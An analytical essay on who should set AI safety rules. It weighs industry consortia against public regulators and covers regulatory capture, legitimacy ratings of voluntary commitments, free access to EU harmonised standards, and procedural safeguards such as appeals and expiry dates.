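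Another argument for letting a private body set the rules is speed. Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs and a critic of self-regulation, complains that the European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. When generative AI took off, lawmakers added new parts to the bill instead of asking whether they needed a different law. He calls the result "a dog's dinner" (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). A consortium could have started again within weeks, but it could also weaken a rule that quickly, before anyone outside had noticed.

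Private bodies can also work across borders without a treaty. OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council in September 2026, as Stan reports. But Altman was asking for governments' help, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also hoped for federal oversight of their own standards body. The leading companies therefore mainly argue that industry should start while governments decide what to do, rather than that it should govern alone.

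Defenders of private standards can also argue that members consent to the rules. Consent is a strong justification for burdens that members place on themselves. A software company that agrees to keep its logs for a year, for example, has accepted the cost of storing them. But safety rules also affect how much risk falls on people who never agreed to them. If a consortium lets agents pay any invoice under $5,000 without a human check, the software company and the hospital have accepted the risk of fraud, but a supplier whose payment goes to a forger has not. Consent is also a weaker justification when a company has to join the consortium to sell to hospitals.

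### What the critics object to

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC on 27 September 2026 that law enforcement and politicians should help design AI safeguards, and that these should be compulsory. "No one thinks self-regulation is enough," he said, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). That claim is too broad, since President Trump has dismissed calls for new AI laws as a "hoax", and he and other opponents of regulation argue that government restrictions would give China the advantage. Gates replied that safeguards would not slow the industry dramatically. Neither prediction is easy to check in advance, and the effect probably depends on the safeguard, since reporting break-ins takes much less time than eight weeks of testing.

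Clegg made his criticism three days earlier, at a conference in Amsterdam. He said companies could not go on "marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years, and called for baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody. He did not think these standards had to require testing before release. As evidence, he cited a public backlash, most visible in cancelled American data centre projects, and said he expected the backlash to get worse without such standards.

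Gates and Clegg are partly addressing different questions. Clegg predicts that the public won't put up with self-regulation, while Gates says that government ought to be involved. Public opinion can be a poor guide to who should decide, since people may accept a private rule because they have never heard of it, or reject a good one because they distrust the companies behind it. Some data centres may also have been cancelled more because of electricity bills than because of concern about who tests the models.

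Four objections run through the wider debate:

- Companies that write rules for themselves will favour themselves, which is Clegg's point about homework.
- The people an AI system harms have no part in the decision. Gabriel Accascina's complaint that SAFE's draft included no international public institution is a version of this.
- Large companies can write rules that small ones can't afford, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere suspects.
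- Voluntary rules can take the place of law, which is why Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding ones.

The evidence on the last objection is mixed. Two days after Gates's interview, the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies while the president still opposed new laws. California's legislators, however, had built SB 53 on the companies' own frameworks. Whether a law passes seems to depend more on legislators wanting one than on the existence of a voluntary rule.

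### Capture by the regulated

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-maker serves the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. Capture can happen without bribery. An official may depend on a company for technical information, hope to work there one day, or hear from its lobbyists far more often than from the people it harms.

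It is hard to prove that large companies have captured a standards body, because a rule that helps them may also make people safer. For example, Google could afford a compulsory $5 million test that a start-up couldn't. That test mostly protects Google if a $200,000 test would find the same dangers, but if only the expensive test finds them, the start-up's complaint is a weak reason to drop it. Someone with no stake in either company has to compare the two tests, and such people are scarce because developers employ many of the experts.

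*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* distinguishes the companies' voluntary commitments, which never had an outside regulator, from capture, in which an industry gradually gains control of one. A consortium that adds independent board members or auditors therefore improves on a company's own promise, but the industry could then capture those members or auditors.

Public bodies are also vulnerable to industry influence. The same paper reports criticism that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice gave industry better access than civil society, and that American lobbying for deregulation influenced how the EU carries out the AI Act. Moving a rule from a consortium to a government therefore doesn't remove companies' influence, but it does give voters, courts and journalists more ways to discover that influence and object to it.

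### A standards body without a charter

In July 2026, within days of the Open Secure AI Alliance's launch, the Cloud Security Alliance criticised it for acting as a standards body without a charter. A charter sets out what a body is for, who belongs to it and how it makes decisions. Without one, a company that dislikes a draft standard can't tell whom to persuade, how many votes it needs or where to appeal.

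The Cloud Security Alliance, which made this criticism, is a non-profit that writes security standards, including a catalogue of controls for AI systems, so it competes with the newcomer for members and attention. That doesn't make the criticism wrong, and the Alliance's experience of running a standards process may help it notice gaps sooner than others would.

In July the criticism was arguably premature, because the new alliance had announced plans for tools and cooperation but no standard. It became more convincing on 4 August, when five companies published SAFE's reporting categories and deadlines on the alliance's behalf. Whoever writes a draft chooses the questions that everyone else will argue about, even if the draft is open to comment. SAFE's draft covers break-ins and leaks, for example, so a group worried about discrimination has to ask for a new category instead of improving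 an existing one.

The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation in September addresses part of the criticism, because the foundation has long run shared projects under written rules. But companies pay for much of its work, so it is more neutral among companies than between companies and the public.

A charter could also leave the most important problem unaddressed. The Coalition for Secure AI's charter prevents it from working on biased AI systems. To answer the criticism fully, the alliance would have to settle the questions about votes, money and penalties that SAFE's draft leaves open, and let people outside the industry help make the decisions.

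### Grading the companies' promises

Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies six conditions for legitimate authority, drawn from political theory, to six ways of governing AI. One of these is frontier developers' voluntary commitments, including the White House and Seoul pledges and three companies' own safety policies. The table compares his ratings for the commitments with those for two public systems, the EU's AI Act and the regulation of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

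| Condition | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: public reasons that those bound by a decision could accept | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: someone can see what was done, demand an explanation and impose consequences | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop an AI system | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
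| Non-domination: people can challenge decisions that affect them | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: decisions happen at the lowest level that works | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: the arrangement survives the failure of one part | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination. On his view, a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Good behaviour by a private body may therefore not be enough to give it the right to set safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the autumn of 2026, which may well have made the public safer, but the public depended on the companies' goodwill and could not have made them do it. Someone who cares only about results will find this less troubling than Pettit would.

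Some of Rost's ratings don't follow from his own questions. He defines legitimacy as giving public reasons that people could reasonably accept, yet he fails the commitments mainly because no democratic body authorised them. Companies do publish reasons for their safety policies, even if many of those reasons are poor. On corrigibility, he rates the commitments too leniently. The question is whether outsiders have enough authority to correct or halt a system, and Rost finds that no institution can compel a developer to do so. He still rates the commitments "strained", because companies can correct themselves, but fails Britain's AI Security Institute because it can't compel them. He acknowledges that another reviewer could reasonably have failed the commitments too.

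The accountability rating is also becoming outdated. Rost found that companies reported on themselves with no outside verification. METR's staff can now see part of what Anthropic does and dispute its account, though they can't impose consequences. This change might move Anthropic from "failing" to "strained" on Rost's scale.

Rost made all 36 ratings himself, using a framework he had designed, and he asks others to repeat the exercise. He admits that his cases can't show whether the voluntary commitments do badly because frontier models are too capable for outsiders to assess or because companies designed the commitments without outside checks. If weak design is to blame, independent auditors and a right of appeal should help a new consortium, but if the models are the problem, a public regulator would struggle too. The FDA's strong ratings suggest that design matters, although most of the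 medical AI it approves does one narrow task.

The ratings mostly measure whether those affected have a say and whether the procedure is open. They provide almost no evidence about whether any of the six systems makes people safer. A body could fail most of Rost's conditions and still prevent accidents, as the nuclear operators' institute probably does.

### When the law relies on a private standard

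The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Whether one nurse watching forty screens counts as oversight is largely decided by CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write the Act's harmonised standards. Rost objects that this process turns ideas such as fairness and human oversight into engineering specifications without the democratic authority of the law itself. Setting the number of screens is partly an engineering question and partly a choice about how much danger patients should accept to save on nurses' wages.

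Until recently, the patient might have had to pay to learn what number the committee chose. Standards bodies sell copies of their standards and use the income to fund their work. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered a method of testing for nickel. The Commission refused because it wanted to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal.

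On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that decision. It had held in 2016, in a dispute over defective gravel under a Dublin youth centre, that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It now ruled that the public's interest in reading these standards outweighed the commercial interest in selling them. Companies may in theory prove that a product is safe in another way, but the court recognised that this can be difficult and expensive, so in practice they have to follow the standard. People also need to read the standard to check whether a product complies.

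The ruling's scope is still debatable. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* reads it as requiring free access because the standards become part of EU law. CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) stresses that copyright protection was not in question, which would leave the standards bodies some control over how people use their copies. The case covered only four standards, but *European Court of Justice Judgment on Free Standards* (2024), from the British trade association BEAMA, expects the ruling to apply in practice to every harmonised standard that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. That would include the AI Act's standards once the Commission cites them.

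Free access to standards could make it harder for some people to help write them. SBS (2024), which represents small businesses in standards work, warned that the ruling must not harm their participation. If standards bodies lose sales and charge more for committee seats, a start-up could read every rule for free but have less influence over them. There is a fair case for replacing the lost income with public money, since the committees do part of a legislature's work.

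The ruling improves openness but not representation. The patient can now look up the number of screens, but she has no vote on it, and the European Parliament, which she helps elect, never debated it.

### Safeguards against particular failures

The founders of a private body can't get their authority from a world election, but they can make it harder for members to abuse their position. For example, a consortium's standard might require companies to keep an agent's logs for a year. The software company behind a hospital's invoice agent sits on the consortium's board, and an unpaid supplier is suing the company. The company proposes cutting the period to a month.

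| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Effect on the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Published minutes | Secrecy | Outsiders learn who proposed the change and why |
| Reserved and funded seats | Exclusion of those harmed | A suppliers' group can explain that forgeries often take months to discover |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Self-interest | The software company can't vote on it |
| Outside appeal | A majority that breaks the rules or ignores objections | An independent panel can send the decision back |
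| Expiry dates | Rules that nobody revisits | The shorter period lapses after two years unless the board renews it |

Minutes help only if people can find the important parts. Schmidt criticised the secrecy of meetings between EU governments, but also observed that the Commission had released so much material that its decisions could become less transparent. A two-page record of each proposal, the votes and the main objections would be more useful to a patients' group than a thousand pages of transcripts. Members would have to leave out flaws that attackers could still exploit, and somebody other than the affected company should decide which flaws to omit.

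Paying for outsiders' seats has a precedent. The European Commission helped create EU-level groups for women and consumers to balance the business lobbies already in Brussels, and Schmidt suggested that governments offer citizens' groups money, information and strategic advice. A group that depends on a consortium for money may hesitate to criticise it, so the grants should last several years and come from a fund that no single sponsor can cut off. An outside representative will also lose many votes. If the board had to answer her objections in writing, she would at least have something to take to a journalist or legislator.

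Conflict-of-interest rules work best when only one company has the conflict. They are much less useful when every developer on the board would save money by deleting logs early. Excluding all the developers would leave nobody who understands the logs, but letting them all vote would let members with a conflict decide. The board could let the developers give evidence and have members who don't build or sell agents decide how long to keep logs.

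The most important detail of an appeals process is who may bring an appeal. If only members may, the process protects companies from one another but doesn't protect the unpaid supplier, which isn't a member. A panel that heard complaints from anyone with a serious stake would protect the supplier too, but it would need a quick way to dismiss weak complaints. Otherwise, a rival could use them to delay every new rule.

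Expiry dates suit a field where models change every few months. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is too slow for AI agents. But if every rule expired, companies could get rid of a strict one by refusing to renew it. The consortium could prevent this by putting expiry dates only on relaxed rules and restoring the stricter rule when a relaxed one expires. In the example, the period for keeping logs would go back to a year.

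Medical regulation offers a way to update rules between those dates. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device describe in advance which changes it plans to make and what would require a new review. Rost considers this the most transferable idea among the systems he studied. A safety framework could likewise let a developer add tests freely but require outside approval before the developer dropped a promise to pause. The FDA can refuse a change or recall the device, and a consortium that copied the procedure would need someone outside the developer with the power to reject changes.
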